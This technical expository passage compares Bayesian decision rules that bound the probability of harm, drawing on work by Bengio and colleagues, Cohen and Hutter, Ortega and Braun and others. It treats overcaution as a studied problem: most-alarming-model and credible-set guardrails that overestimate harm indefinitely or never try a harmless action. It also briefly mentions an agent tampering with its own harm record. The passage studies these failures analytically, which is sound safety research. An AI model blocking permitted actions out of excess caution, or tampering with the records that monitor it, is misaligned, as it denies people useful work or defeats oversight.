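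This violates the sure-thing principle. Cattaneo reports that very few of the criteria he considers satisfy the principle when losses are bounded. Those that do include the counterpart of the joint-score rule but not that of the credible-set rule.

### Continuity at zero

Cattaneo's criteria use likelihoods instead of posterior weights. He divides each model's likelihood by that of the best-fitting model, which therefore has a relative likelihood of one. One criterion minimises the largest product of relative likelihood and loss. When the priors are equal, it leads to the same choices as the joint-score rule. Another minimises the worst loss among models whose relative likelihood exceeds a threshold, much like the credible-set rule. A third, essential minimax, minimises the worst loss among models with a positive likelihood, however small.

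All three use a function φ that turns a relative likelihood into a weight between zero and one:

- For the joint-score counterpart, φ(x) = x.
- For the threshold criterion, φ(x) jumps from zero to one at the threshold.
- For essential minimax, φ(x) = 1 for every positive x, and φ(0) = 0.

Cattaneo calls a criterion consistent if, with two models, its evaluation of an action tends to the loss under the first model as the likelihood ratio in favour of that model grows without limit. He states that criteria of this kind are consistent exactly when φ is continuous at zero. Under the usual regularity conditions, consistency is also necessary and sufficient for the decisions to become optimal as data accumulate. In *The likelihood approach to statistical decision problems*, Cattaneo describes this optimality as the loss from the chosen decision tending, with probability one, to the lowest possible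 loss.

Essential minimax is not consistent, because its φ jumps at zero. In the coin example, essential minimax and the most-alarming-model rule both forecast 0.9 for action A after any number of tosses.

The family also allows intermediate degrees of caution. Cattaneo raises the relative likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the loss. Powers near zero approach essential minimax, and very large powers approach the rule of trusting the best-fitting model. In the coin example, a power of one half delays the switch to A from the 10th balanced toss to the 20th, and a power of two brings it forward to the 6th. Every positive power is continuous at zero, so the agent always switches to A eventually.

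A theorem in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) gives a similar condition for rules that average over models. Before averaging the forecasts, a cautious agent changes the posterior weights to make the action look as bad as possible. A function φ limits these changes, so that a group of models with a combined posterior weight of x can receive a new weight of at most φ(x), where φ is continuous, increasing and concave, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. The averaged models that the agent can reach in this way form what the paper calls an ambiguity set, and the agent uses the worst forecast from any model in the set.

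For example, if φ(x) is 2x up to a maximum of one, the agent can at most double the weight of any group. In the coin example, its forecast for A is then 0.9 times twice the rival's weight. The forecast falls below 0.1 at the 14th balanced toss, and the agent switches to A.

Theorem 8 of the paper states that the worst-case value converges to the value under the true model if three conditions hold in addition to these limits on φ:

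- The posterior concentrates on the true parameter.
- The models change continuously with the parameter, in the sense that a small change in the parameter changes the probability of every event by only a small amount.
- The loss is bounded, and the statistic that summarises it changes continuously with the distribution of losses.

The statistic can be something other than an average, such as expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Banks use expected shortfall to measure market risk.

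When harm is yes-or-no and there are countably many models, a short argument gives the same conclusion. If the rivals' combined posterior weight is ε, their new weight is at most φ(ε), so each forecast is within φ(ε) of the true harm probability. Since φ is continuous and φ(0) = 0, this error goes to zero as ε does. The regret is at most φ(ε)/(1 − φ(ε)), by the same steps as for the averaging rule.

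The theorem also covers continuous parameters, where single values have zero posterior weight and the products in Lemma 3.2 are all zero. Suppose an agent has a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and an action causes harm with that probability. If the agent can double weights, its forecast is the average over the upper half of the posterior. When half the tosses are heads, the forecast is about 0.539 after 100 tosses and 0.504 after 10,000.

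Van Oosten and Wang leave the convergence of optimal decisions to further work, but for yes-or-no harm it follows from their Proposition 9. Under the same conditions on the posterior, the models and φ, the largest difference between the probability a member of the ambiguity set assigns to an event and the event's true probability tends to zero. The forecasts for all actions therefore become accurate together, so the regret tends to zero.

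The most-alarming-model rule violates the requirement that φ be continuous. It can give all the weight to a model whose posterior weight is almost zero, which would require φ(x) = 1 for every positive x. For action A in the coin example, the ambiguity set would still contain the rival coin after any number of tosses, so it would never shrink to the true model.

### The cost of caution

A cautious rule may do better when the alarming model is true and worse when it is false. The table gives the probability of harm after ten tosses in the coin example, averaged over every possible number of heads. The last column weights the two coins equally, as the prior does.

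| Rule | If the coin is fair | If the coin is the 0.8 one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | 0.017 | 0.197 | 0.107 |
| Averaging | 0.038 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| Joint-score | 0.038 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| Credible-set, α = 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Most-alarming-model | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The joint-score rule makes the same choices here as the averaging rule, which has the lowest possible average. The credible-set rule has a slightly higher average but is much closer to the minimum of 0.1 for the 0.8 coin. The most-alarming-model rule always chooses B, which is the best choice for the 0.8 coin, but it doesn't use the tosses, so its average would still be 0.1 after a million of them.

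Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first in their list of open problems, and in his summary of the paper Bengio asks whether a system can avoid underestimating harm without "massively" overestimating it. They are concerned that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still wrongly predict harm. The coin example shows that the most-alarming-model rule can overestimate harm forever even when the data refute the false theory.

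Under the premises of Proposition 3.3, the results above solve the problem for the other two rules. The joint score never exceeds the true harm probability by more than ε, and the credible-set forecast becomes exact once ε is small enough. If the data cannot distinguish the true model from an alarming rival, ε stays large and these results do not help. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. In their later design for an AI predictor, the guardrail uses the posterior forecast, which averages over models, instead of searching for the most alarming one.

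## Guarantees when the data are not independent

The earlier convergence results require the posterior weight of the true model to tend to one, and the proof that it does assumed independent draws from one distribution. Many agents' data do not fit this assumption. Today's weather depends on yesterday's, and a patient's response to a drug depends on earlier doses. A model of such data gives each new observation a probability that depends on all the earlier ones, and the likelihood p(D | m) is the product of these probabilities. Bayes' rule still applies, but the posterior weight of the true model may not tend to one.

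Suppose two models have equal prior weight. Under the true model, the first observation is a 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise a 0. Under the rival, it is certain to be a 1. Under both models, every later observation is a fair coin toss. A first observation of 0 rules out the rival, but a 1 reduces the true model's weight to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.091. Every later toss multiplies both likelihoods by one half, so the weight stays there forever.

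The evidence from each observation can also shrink gradually. Suppose that the true model is a fair coin and that the rival assigns heads a probability of 0.5 + 1/(n + 2) on toss n. The rival's forecasts start out badly wrong, but they approach the true ones so quickly that infinitely many tosses yield an expected total of only about 0.9 nats of evidence, which the agent in the original coin example gets from four tosses.

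### A floor under the true model's weight

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true model's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, no matter how the observations depend on each other. They assume only that there are countably many candidate models, which need not be distinct, and that the true one has positive prior weight.

The proof follows the inverse of the weight, V = 1/p(m₀ | D). Let q(z) be the agent's own probability for the next observation z, averaged over its posterior. Seeing z multiplies the true model's weight by p(z | m₀, D)/q(z), so it multiplies V by q(z)/p(z | m₀, D). Since z occurs with probability p(z | m₀, D), the expected new value of V is

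Σ p(z | m₀, D) · V · q(z)/p(z | m₀, D) = V · Σ q(z) ≤ V

The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model, and the agent's probabilities for these add up to at most one. V therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale (Lemma 4.1 of the paper). In the two-model example, V starts at 2 and then becomes 1 with probability 0.9 or 11 with probability 0.1, so its average is still 2.

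Ville's inequality, which an earlier section used for the odds of a group of rivals, also applies to V. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price that never rises on average. An investor buys a share and sells it if the price ever reaches k times what she paid. If that happened with probability above 1/k, she would make a profit on average, because the price cannot be negative. She cannot expect a profit from a price that never rises on average, so the probability is at most 1/k.

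V starts at 1/p(m₀). Setting k = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ,

p(m₀ | D) ≥ δ · p(m₀) at every step, forever.

In the original coin example, with δ = 0.05, the fair coin's weight stays above 0.025 forever with probability at least 0.95. Eight heads in a row at the start would push the weight below 0.025.

The two-model example shows that the floor is nearly as high as it can be. With δ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5, the proposition's floor is 0.05, and the weight gets stuck at 0.091 with probability 0.1. If the true model's prior were 0.01, the floor would be 0.001 and the weight would get stuck at 0.00101. Bengio and colleagues use this construction (Remark B.2) to show that the weight can end up arbitrarily close to the floor with probability δ.

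### From the floor to a bound on harm

The floor leads to two bounds on the true harm probability of an action. The first uses the joint score J(a), the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The true model's own product cannot exceed J(a), so h(a, m₀) is at most J(a)/p(m₀ | D). Replacing the unknown weight by its floor gives Proposition 4.3: with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

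h(a, m₀) ≤ J(a) / (δ · p(m₀))

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound, and it is often useless. With a prior of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the probability of harm is below 0.01 only if the joint score is below 0.00025. For larger scores the bound soon exceeds one, which tells us nothing because no probability is greater than one.

The second bound uses the credible set, whose members each have at least a fraction α of the running total of the weights. Suppose that α is less than δ · p(m₀). As long as the true model's weight stays above its floor, it also stays above α. The running total never exceeds one, so the true model passes the test and belongs to the set at every step (Proposition 4.4). Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had proved nearly the same result in 2022 for agents that learn by imitation. If the true model is in the set, the worst forecast in the set is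 at least as high as the true one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

h(a, m₀) ≤ W(a)

The bound in Proposition 4.5 never exceeds one, unlike the weak bound. It also holds from the first observation, whereas Proposition 3.3, the bound for independent data, holds only after an unknown number of observations. However, the agent must accept a probability δ of failure and choose α without knowing which model is true. With a uniform prior over K models, α must be below δ/K. Finding the credible set also takes more computation than approximating the posterior alone.

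To illustrate the bound's effect, suppose that in the two-model example action A is certain to cause harm under the true model and certain not to under the rival. Action B causes harm with probability 0.2 under both. After a misleading observation of 1, the five rules assign the actions the following values.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | 0 | 0.2 | A |
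| Averaging | 0.091 | 0.2 | A |
| Joint-score | 0.091 | 0.182 | A |
| Most-alarming-model | 1 | 0.2 | B |
| Credible-set, α = 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 | B |

An agent that follows any of the first three rules chooses A forever, with a regret of 0.8. With independent data, the joint-score rule led to the least harmful action, but the most-alarming-model rule could fail to do so.

Reversing the models' forecasts for A makes it harmless under the true model and certain to cause harm under the rival. After a misleading 1, the agent chooses B under all five rules and has a regret of 0.2 forever. Proposition 4.5 holds throughout, because a forecast of 1 for a harmless action is still an upper bound on its probability of harm.

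The credible-set rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen action is no more harmful than the lowest W(a) among the available actions. If one of these actions is to do nothing, and every model in the set gives it a harm probability below 0.01, then under this guarantee the agent never takes an action with a harm probability above 0.01. The regret can be as large as W(a₀) − h(a₀, m₀), the amount by which the set overestimates the harm of the best action, and this difference need not shrink.

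Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the same floor for a different purpose. Their idealised agent keeps the smallest set of top-ranked models whose combined weight exceeds β, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward over that set. It can also let a human mentor choose. They ask whether this agent will ever cause some event E that has never happened before.

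The set of candidates is rich enough to include a variant of the true model in which everything is the same until E happens and rewards are zero ever after. Until E happens the two models fit the data equally well, so the variant's weight stays at a fixed multiple c of the true model's. The floor under the true model is therefore a floor under the variant too. If β is high enough, the variant stays in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time itself is at most

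(1 − β) / (c · p(m₀))

If the true model has a prior of 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.99995 is needed to keep this below 5 per cent. The agent is safe here because the data cannot rule out a false model.

### Forecasts that merge

The agent with only 0.091 of its weight on the true model still assigns the correct probabilities to every later toss, because the coin is fair under both models. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts converge in this way under quite general conditions. Their theorem compares two probability distributions over infinite sequences, P and Q. It assumes that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. Then, with probability one under P, the forecasts merge, which means that the total variation distance between them tends to zero. This distance is the largest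 difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any future event, given the observations so far.

For a Bayesian agent, P is the true model and Q is the agent's forecast, averaged over all its models. Q gives every event at least p(m₀) times its true probability, so the condition holds whenever the true model's prior weight, p(m₀), is positive. Marcus Hutter notes in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) that the result does not require independence, stationarity or identifiability.

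The expected number of bad forecasts the agent makes is also limited. The probability of the data under the true model is at most 1/p(m₀) times their probability under Q. The average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is the expected sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true forecast and the agent's at each step. The total over all time is therefore at most log(1/p(m₀)), or 0.693 nats for a prior of 0.5. By Pinsker's inequality, each step at which the agent misjudges the probability of some next observation by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 nats to this total. An endless run therefore has fewer than 35 such steps on average with a prior of 0.5, and fewer than 347 with a prior of 1/1,024.

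Merging is enough for good decisions if the data show what every action would have led to. For example, a town that must decide each night whether to close a flood barrier learns the height of the river either way. Its harm forecasts for both actions become accurate, and its regret under the averaging rule is at most twice the larger forecast error. The regret therefore tends to zero even if the true model's weight does not tend to one. An agent that sees only the consequences of its own actions has no such guarantee for the actions it avoids.

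Merging also does not help when harm itself is missing from the data, as in the table above. Bengio and colleagues discuss a case where the data contain only a record of harm. Under one model the record indicates whether harm occurred, and under another "harm" means whatever is recorded as harm. As long as the recording process works, the two models fit equally well, so the data cannot favour the first. But the true model stays in the credible set until the first failure, with a probability that approaches one as α tends to zero. If that model counts tampering with the record as harm, an agent that takes the set into account can avoid the first act of tampering.

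*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. For example, an agent may have a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads. If the coin is fair, the long-run share of heads is one half with probability one, but the agent gives that event probability zero after any number of tosses. The total variation distance between the agent's beliefs and the true distribution over all future tosses therefore stays at one, even though the agent's forecast for the next toss converges to 0.5.

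*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, under a Bayesian interpretation, Blackwell and Dubins's result concerns only one forecaster's beliefs. That forecaster expects another's forecasts to come to agree with its own, though both may be wrong. For the result to apply to accuracy, an agent's prior must give the true model positive weight.

Merging concerns the averaged forecast, while the cautious rules rely on individual models. Cohen and Hutter prove a matching result for their set of top-ranked models: with probability one, the largest total variation distance between the true model and any model in the set tends to zero. The proof combines three facts:

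- Every model's weight converges to some limit, and the true model's limit is positive.
- Any model whose forecasts do not merge with the true ones loses its weight.
- The limits of the weights add up to one.

The third fact, which is new, rules out some share of the weight moving forever to models further down the list. A finite group of models whose weights have positive limits therefore ends up with almost all the weight, and the top-ranked set eventually contains only members of that group. Each member merges with the truth, and because the group is finite, so does whichever member is worst at each time.

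The same argument works for the credible set with any fixed α, since a model outside the finite group eventually has too little weight to be included. If harm is among the observations, only models that match the true model's predictions about everything the agent will see, but differ about actions it does not take, can raise W(a) permanently.

### Data from Markov chains

The true model's weight tends to one if situations where the models disagree keep recurring. Suppose the true model always gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the rival gives it 0.5 on dry days and 0.8 on wet days. If one day in five is wet in the long run, the log ratio grows on average by 0.2 × 0.223, or 0.045 nats a day, so the agent needs five times as many tosses as in the original example. If the weather turned permanently dry, the log ratio would stop growing and the rival would keep some weight.

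Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, prove consistency for data of this kind. A context, such as the season, follows a Markov chain, which means that the next context depends only on the present one. In each context the agent observes a random quantity, such as demand for a product, whose distribution has an unknown parameter. The main assumptions are:

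- There are finitely many contexts, and the agent knows the probabilities of moving between them.
- The chain can reach every context from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period.
- Given the context, each observation is independent of the past.
- The parameter set is compact and convex, and the prior density has a positive lower bound on it.
- The density of the observations is positive and continuous in the parameter, and an integrable function bounds its logarithm.
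- The agent's decisions do not affect the data.

Under the second assumption, each context occurs a fixed fraction of the time in the long run. The average log-likelihood then converges uniformly over parameter values, much as it does for independent data. The posterior density falls exponentially wherever the limit of this average is below its maximum. If the model is correct and different parameters give different distributions, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter.

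Milz and colleagues then consider an agent that minimises a discounted sum of future costs, in which a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. They prove that, if costs are bounded, the lowest expected cost under the agent's posterior converges to the true lowest expected cost, uniformly over all starting points. The proof bounds the error in the total by the error in a one-step forecast divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.95 the total error can be up to 20 times the one-step error. The same bound holds for every fixed policy, so the true expected cost of following the agent's chosen policy also converges to the minimum.

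Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, study an agent that may weigh bad outcomes more heavily than an average would and whose policy can depend on its current beliefs. They prove that the agent's optimal cost converges uniformly and that, in each state, its action approaches the set of truly optimal actions. But they assume that the posterior mean converges to the true parameter and the posterior variance to zero, rather than deriving this from the dependence in the data.

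They defend the assumption with the example of a warehouse whose daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with unknown mean. The gamma prior is equivalent to having already observed b days with a total demand of a. After t more days, the posterior mean is (a + total demand)/(b + t), and the posterior variance is that mean divided by b + t. With a = b = 1 and a total demand of 300 over 100 days, the mean is 2.98 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The stock depends on earlier stock and orders, but the daily demands are independent of each other, so the ordinary law of large numbers is enough. As in the model of Milz and colleagues, the agent would see the same demand whatever it ordered.

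### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a small simulated bandit problem, in which the agent's choices affect its data. A bandit is a machine with several arms, each of which gives a random reward. Theirs has 10 arms, and a list of ten zeros and ones describes the features of each. The simulation draws these lists at random, and the agent knows them. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list, v*, have a 1. The reward varies around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists.

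If a reward exceeds the mean of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Each pull of the best arm therefore kills the agent with probability 0.5. The agent chooses arms at random under a Boltzmann policy with temperature 2, which gives higher probability to arms with higher expected rewards under its posterior. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The data are not independent draws from one distribution, because the policy changes as the agent learns.

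Before each step a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold C, and if no arm remains the episode ends. The experiment compared four ways of making the estimate:

- the forecast of the most alarming model, as in Proposition 3.3
- the worst forecast in the credible set, as in Proposition 4.5
- the forecast averaged over the posterior
- the true harm probability, which a real guardrail could not know and which makes this one a "cheating" guardrail.

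The premises of Proposition 3.3 would fail here even if the data were independent, because two different hidden lists can predict the same rewards. For example, if no arm has the third feature, the third entry of the hidden list has no effect on the rewards.

Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the cheating guardrail prevented all deaths when the threshold C was small enough, but the death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1. Even perfect knowledge of the harm probabilities does not make C = 0.1 safe, because the threshold applies to each pull separately, and an episode has up to 25 pulls. The averaging guardrail also prevented all deaths at small thresholds, but not at larger ones.

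| Mean reward, compared with the best arm | Probability of death per pull | Probability of death in 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 2 lower | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| 3 lower | 0.0013 | 0.03 |
| 4 lower | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |

With C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail allows the arms in the second row of the table and below. An agent that always pulled an arm two below the best would die in 44 per cent of full-length episodes. Every reduction in risk lowers the agent's reward by at least one unit per pull. A record of no deaths is not enough to recommend a guardrail, because one that blocked every arm at the first step would also prevent all deaths.

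Lowering α makes the credible-set guardrail block more arms, because it adds models to the set, and extra models can only raise the harm estimates. At the first step all 1,024 lists have equal weight, and the set contains about 1/α of them: two for α = 0.5, ten for α = 0.1 and all 1,024 for α below 1/1,024. Later in the episode, when α is close to 0, the set still contains almost every list that the rewards have not made extremely unlikely.

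Proposition 4.5 gives a useful guarantee only when α is very small. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so guaranteeing that the bound holds throughout an episode with probability 0.95 requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero at about α = 0.001, so the proposition guarantees nothing at larger values such as α = 0.1.

In the experiment, the bound held far more often than that. Bengio and colleagues counted how often the worst forecast in the set was at least as high as the true harm probability, and it usually was, even for large α. But they counted all the arms together, and most of the successes at large α came from the less dangerous ones. For an arm with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

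The best arm has the highest mean because the hidden list happens to match its features unusually well, which helps to explain this result. Most other lists give the arm a lower mean, and a list that puts the mean just one unit too low cuts the estimated harm probability from 0.5 to 0.16. A small set of lists may contain none that estimates this arm's mean correctly. For a poor arm, the typical error is an overestimate. An agent that chose α from the overall success rate would therefore be least protected from the arm most likely to destroy it.

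## When the agent's own choices determine what it learns

The agent in the bandit experiment saw rewards only from the arms it pulled, so its choices determined its data. An agent like this can stop learning even though the true model is among its candidates and a simple experiment would reveal it.

Suppose an agent knows that action B has a harm probability of 0.1. Action A has a harm probability of 0 under one model and 0.4 under another, and the two models have equal prior weight. Only the results of A can distinguish the models. The averaging rule assigns A a harm probability of 0.2, so the agent chooses B. The results of B are equally likely under both models, so the posterior doesn't change and the agent keeps choosing B. If A is harmless, the agent never finds out and has a regret of 0.1 at every step.

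Three harmless trials of A would change the agent's choice. Each one multiplies the odds of the dangerous model by 0.6, so after three, that model's weight would be 0.178 and the predicted harm of A would be 0.071. But the agent never tries A. The table shows the minimum weight on the dangerous model that keeps the agent from choosing A under each rule.

| Rule | Weight of the dangerous model that keeps the agent from trying A |
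|---|---|
| Single-model | above 0.5 |
| Averaging | above 0.25 |
| Joint-score | above 0.2 |
| Credible-set, α = 0.05 | 0.05 or more |
| Most-alarming-model | anything above zero |

The rules that protect the agent best from a dangerous A are also the most likely to stop it from discovering a harmless one.

### The conditions under which learning stops

Economists call this incomplete learning. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied an agent that may sacrifice some reward now for information useful later. They showed that the agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth, and that in some problems the best strategy leaves the agent ignorant.

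Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, adapt these results to problems with finitely many actions and models. Stated for harm, an action and a belief can be the end point of learning only if they meet two conditions:

- Every model that still has weight gives the same probabilities as the true model to what the agent observes when it takes the action.
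- The action has the lowest predicted harm under the belief.

Action B and the equal weights meet both conditions. The agent keeps taking B and is right about it. It is uncertain only about A, which it never takes.

The theorem assumes that the true model has positive prior weight, that the agent observes the consequences of its actions, and that the best strategy and the best action at the limiting belief are unique. The proof first shows that each model's weight is a martingale and therefore converges. Next, if the agent takes an action infinitely often, the models with positive weight in the limit must make the same predictions about its results, because otherwise the data would keep changing their weights. Finally, an action whose results cannot change the agent's beliefs has no value as an experiment, so the agent will keep taking it only if it has the best expected immediate outcome.

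### Patience

The averaging rule counts only harm at the next step, but trying A could reduce harm at every later step. Suppose the agent instead minimises total future harm, discounted by a factor of γ per step. Its best alternative to choosing B forever is to choose A until A first causes harm, then switch to B. With equal weights on the two models, this plan is better if γ is above 0.83. With γ = 0.95, the agent tries A unless the dangerous model's weight is above 0.74. With γ = 0.99, that threshold rises to 0.93.

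An agent can give up on the better action too early, even if it is patient. In Battigalli and Lanzani's example, a safe action always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or 0. The probability of a 3 is 1/2 under a bad model and 5/6 under a good one, so the risky action pays 1.5 or 2.5 on average. An agent that ignores the future takes the risky action as long as its weight on the bad model is below 0.5. If that weight starts at 0.4, a single 0 in the first two rounds raises it above 0.5, and the agent switches to the safe action forever. When the good model is true, the agent makes this switch with probability 0.31.

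A more patient agent requires more evidence before it stops. If it continued until the bad model's weight reached 0.9, the probability of wrongly stopping would be at most 0.074, by Ville's inequality. If the bad model is true, the agent eventually stops with probability one and then takes the right action forever, though it never becomes certain that it is right.

However patient a Bayesian agent is, a bad enough prior can stop it from exploring. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier result that a bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, as long as the policy yields some reward. The prior only has to give enough weight to models in which departing from the policy leads to disaster.

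Yet Easley and Kiefer (1989) showed, in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, that an agent always has a policy that is nearly optimal for its own objective and lets it learn every parameter the data can identify. For example, an agent that discounts the future can postpone its experiments until they hardly affect its objective, but the delay does not make them less dangerous to the people they may harm.

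### Estimates that get stuck

An agent with a continuum of actions can gradually stop learning. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies an agent that re-estimates one parameter after every observation and acts as if the estimate were exact. Engineers call this certainty-equivalence control, and it is the single-model rule with a new estimate at each step.

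In one of their applications, a doctor already knows how patients respond to the standard dose of a drug, but not how the response changes with the dose. The doctor learns nothing by prescribing the standard dose, and little by prescribing a dose very close to it.

In their simulation, the response is θ times the agent's control, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5, and the agent sets the control by subtracting 1 from its estimate of θ. If the estimate were exactly 1, the control would be zero, the response would be pure noise, and the estimate would stay at 1 forever. The estimate converged to 1 in 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, and it did not move away from 1 in any of these runs when the simulation ran for 30,000 periods instead of 10,000.

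For this linear model with normal noise, Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate must converge to one of two values. It converges to the truth if the sum of the squared controls grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The second outcome has positive probability. An estimate near the uninformative value leads to a small control, which produces data too weak to move the estimate.

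Learning succeeds with probability one if the agent can rule out the uninformative value in advance. For example, if it knew that θ was at least 1.5, its control would always be at least 0.5. Each period would then add at least 0.25 to the sum, which would grow without limit.

In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) describe a similar trap for Bayesian agents. They call a belief critical if the best action under it is uninformative. Near a critical belief, the agent's actions reveal little, so its belief moves in small steps. Suppose each step either halves the distance to the critical belief or increases it by half, with equal probability. The expected distance does not change, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75. After 50 steps of each kind, the distance is less than a millionth of its original size.

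If the logarithm of the distance between the agent's belief and the critical belief falls on average, whichever direction the belief approaches from, an agent that starts near the critical belief is likely to converge to it. If the logarithm rises on average, the probability of convergence is zero. Loertscher and McLennan also show that such traps can persist when the agent cares about the future, if it discounts the future heavily enough.

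### Exploration

The simplest remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action other than the one its rule recommends. Keskin and Zeevi trace the idea to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 proposed trying each option on a fixed schedule. If the agent tries A at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it will learn whether A is harmless because it tries A infinitely often, but it tries A only 20 times in the first million steps. If A is dangerous and the agent keeps to the schedule regardless, those 20 trials cause six more harmful events on average than B would.

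In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, exploration depends on the posterior. At each step the agent draws one model at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and takes the action that is best under that model. When the two models have equal weights, the agent tries A half the time.

If A is harmless, each trial makes the agent more likely to choose A again. It chooses B 2.5 times on average over its lifetime, for a total regret of 0.25. If A is dangerous, the agent tries it 2.5 times on average before the first harmful event rules out the harmless model, for a total regret of 0.75. Averaged over the two models, Thompson sampling has a total regret of 0.5. Never trying A has an average regret of 0.05 per step, so it is worse after ten steps.

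Sometimes very little exploration is enough. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) considers a retailer that bids for online advertising. Once the retailer bids zero, it learns nothing more about clicks, but a single positive bid restores learning, so an agent that samples from its posterior needs only one draw that favours bidding. Keskin and Zeevi also propose limiting how much past data the agent uses in its estimates, which keeps old data from holding the estimate at the uninformative value without forcing the agent to explore.

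These remedies may worsen average performance. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) discusses a seller who is learning how demand depends on price. The optimal Bayesian policy performs best on average over the demand models in the prior, but it can settle on the wrong price. A seller who will face only one true model may prefer a policy that always learns it, even if that policy performs worse on average.

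Leike and colleagues extend Thompson sampling to environments where actions can have delayed consequences. The agent draws a model, follows that model's best policy for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, and then draws again. If the candidate models are countable and include the true one, the expected difference between the best achievable value and the agent's value tends to zero, where value is the discounted future reward from the agent's current position.

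In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain why this works. The true model's weight doesn't tend to zero, so the agent draws that model infinitely often and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false model predicts that another policy would do even better, the agent eventually draws that model, tests the policy and finds that the prediction was wrong.

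### The Bayesian control rule

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2010) derive a general form of Thompson sampling, which they call the Bayesian control rule. A designer supplies a policy suited to each candidate model, and the agent mixes these policies according to the models' posterior weights.

The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. In the example with A and B, the policy for the harmless model always chooses A, and the policy for the dangerous model always chooses B. If the agent drew the harmless model, chose A, and treated that choice as evidence, it would rule out the dangerous model, whose policy never chooses A. It would then be certain that A was harmless before seeing any result. Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating actions as interventions, so that only observations change the weights.

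They prove that, with finitely many models, the agent's action probabilities converge almost surely to those of the policy for the true model if two conditions hold:

- Boundedness: for any δ > 0 there is a constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the evidence against each rival stays within C of its expected value. This must hold for any set of time steps and any of the policies.
- Consistency: if a rival is indistinguishable from the true model while the agent follows the true model's policy, the rival's own policy must converge to that policy.

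Boundedness keeps the true model's weight above a positive level with high probability, so the agent keeps using the right policy. Any rival whose predictions differ from the true model's under this policy then loses its weight. By consistency, the remaining rivals recommend the same actions as the true model, so the agent acts the same way whichever of them it draws. In *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (2010), Ortega and Braun compare consistency to the sure-thing principle.

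Both conditions are demanding. Even independent coin tosses violate boundedness, because the evidence differs from its expected value by an amount that grows like the square root of the number of tosses. The example with A and B violates consistency. If A is dangerous, the right policy always chooses B. Choosing B cannot provide evidence against the model in which A is harmless, yet A is the best choice under that model. Thompson sampling still converges there, because the agent tries A whenever it draws that model. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the convergence theorem of Leike and colleagues does not assume them.

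### Harm that the agent cannot undo

Suppose harm from A is fatal to the agent and harm from B is only a minor injury. If A is dangerous, an agent that uses Thompson sampling as before will keep trying A until it dies.

Leike and colleagues need an extra assumption, recoverability, to show that the agent's average regret over time tends to zero. Recoverability roughly means that earlier mistakes don't permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that without it, even an agent that knows the true model and maximises discounted reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because the agent may accept a permanent loss, which it discounts, in exchange for a small gain now.

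The agent's value converges without this assumption, because the agent is compared with the best policy starting from the agent's current situation. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap therefore counts as acting optimally, since the best policy would do just as badly from there.

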